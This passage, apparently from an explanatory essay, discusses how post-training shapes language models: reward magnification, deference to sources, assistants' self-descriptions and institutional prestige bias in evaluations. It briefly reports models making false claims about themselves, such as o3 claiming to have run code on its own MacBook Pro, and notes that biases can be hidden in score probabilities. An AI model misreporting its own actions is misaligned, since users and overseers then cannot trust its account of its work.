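The same training also magnifies a preference for correct answers. If raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, the difference in reward is about 1.39, or seven times as large. Confidence should therefore matter mostly when the possible answers are equally good, or when raters can't tell which is right. As the robot experiments showed, a reward model can also learn the wrong feature even when the preferences are perfect.

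Post-training may also affect some kinds of deference more than others. Most of the models that Kumar and Chopra tested followed a "verified source" more readily than a user, perhaps because the models had been trained not to give in to users. But Kumar and Chopra didn't compare the models with their base versions, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from post-training.

### How assistants describe themselves

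An assistant that calls itself patient, curious and conscientious may have learned this at any of several stages of training. People often describe themselves favourably, so pretraining text contains many examples. Marks and colleagues explain that post-training then reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers, and a character who gives such answers would presumably have an attractive personality.

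Some of models' self-descriptions almost certainly come from pretraining, like Claude's claim to be wearing a blazer. Similarly, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar.

Text about AI systems is another possible source. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many statements describing an assistant called Pangolin as answering in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Documents that describe AI assistants as modest or as respectful towards experts could shape an assistant in the same way.

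A model's flattering description of itself on a personality questionnaire doesn't reveal where the flattery came from. A comparison with the base model would help if the base model also played an assistant and not, say, a job applicant. Favourable traits aren't always signs of high status, either. An assistant that describes itself as warm and humble is being likeable, which may lead it to defer more and sound less authoritative.

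The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues compared a base model with a finished assistant, but it measured preferences between tasks. Nobody has reported a similar comparison for deference to universities.

### Whether post-training fixed names but not universities

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that post-training has removed discrimination by name but not by institutional prestige. In its first experiment, applicants from MIT scored 0.297 points higher on a 10-point scale than applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, while names made no significant difference. *Prestige over merit* suggests a similar explanation, that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but haven't targeted institutional status.

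This is plausible. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* cites an earlier study of hiring in which bias towards prestigious education persisted after post-training had reduced demographic bias. But the paper's own experiments can't show that post-training removed a name bias, because all four models were finished assistants and their base models may never have had one.

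The comparison is also limited because it used only one name for each ethnic group, such as John Smith or Omar Al-Hassan.

A model could show the same pattern without any correction. A degree from MIT is some evidence of ability because getting in is hard, but a name is hardly any evidence. A base model trained to predict careful human evaluators might therefore respond to universities and ignore names. If it had learned from prejudiced evaluators, it would respond to both, and post-training would have had to remove the response to names to produce the same pattern.

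Post-training might also hide a preference instead of removing it. *Prestige over merit* cites an audit of nine models in which some biases looked weak in the models' scores but reappeared in the probabilities behind those scores. Suppose a model gives a paper from a famous university a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives the same paper from an obscure university a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Its most likely score is 7 both times, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Reporting only the most likely score would hide this difference in a base model too, so the finding shows that audits of final scores can miss a bias, but not that post-training concealed it.
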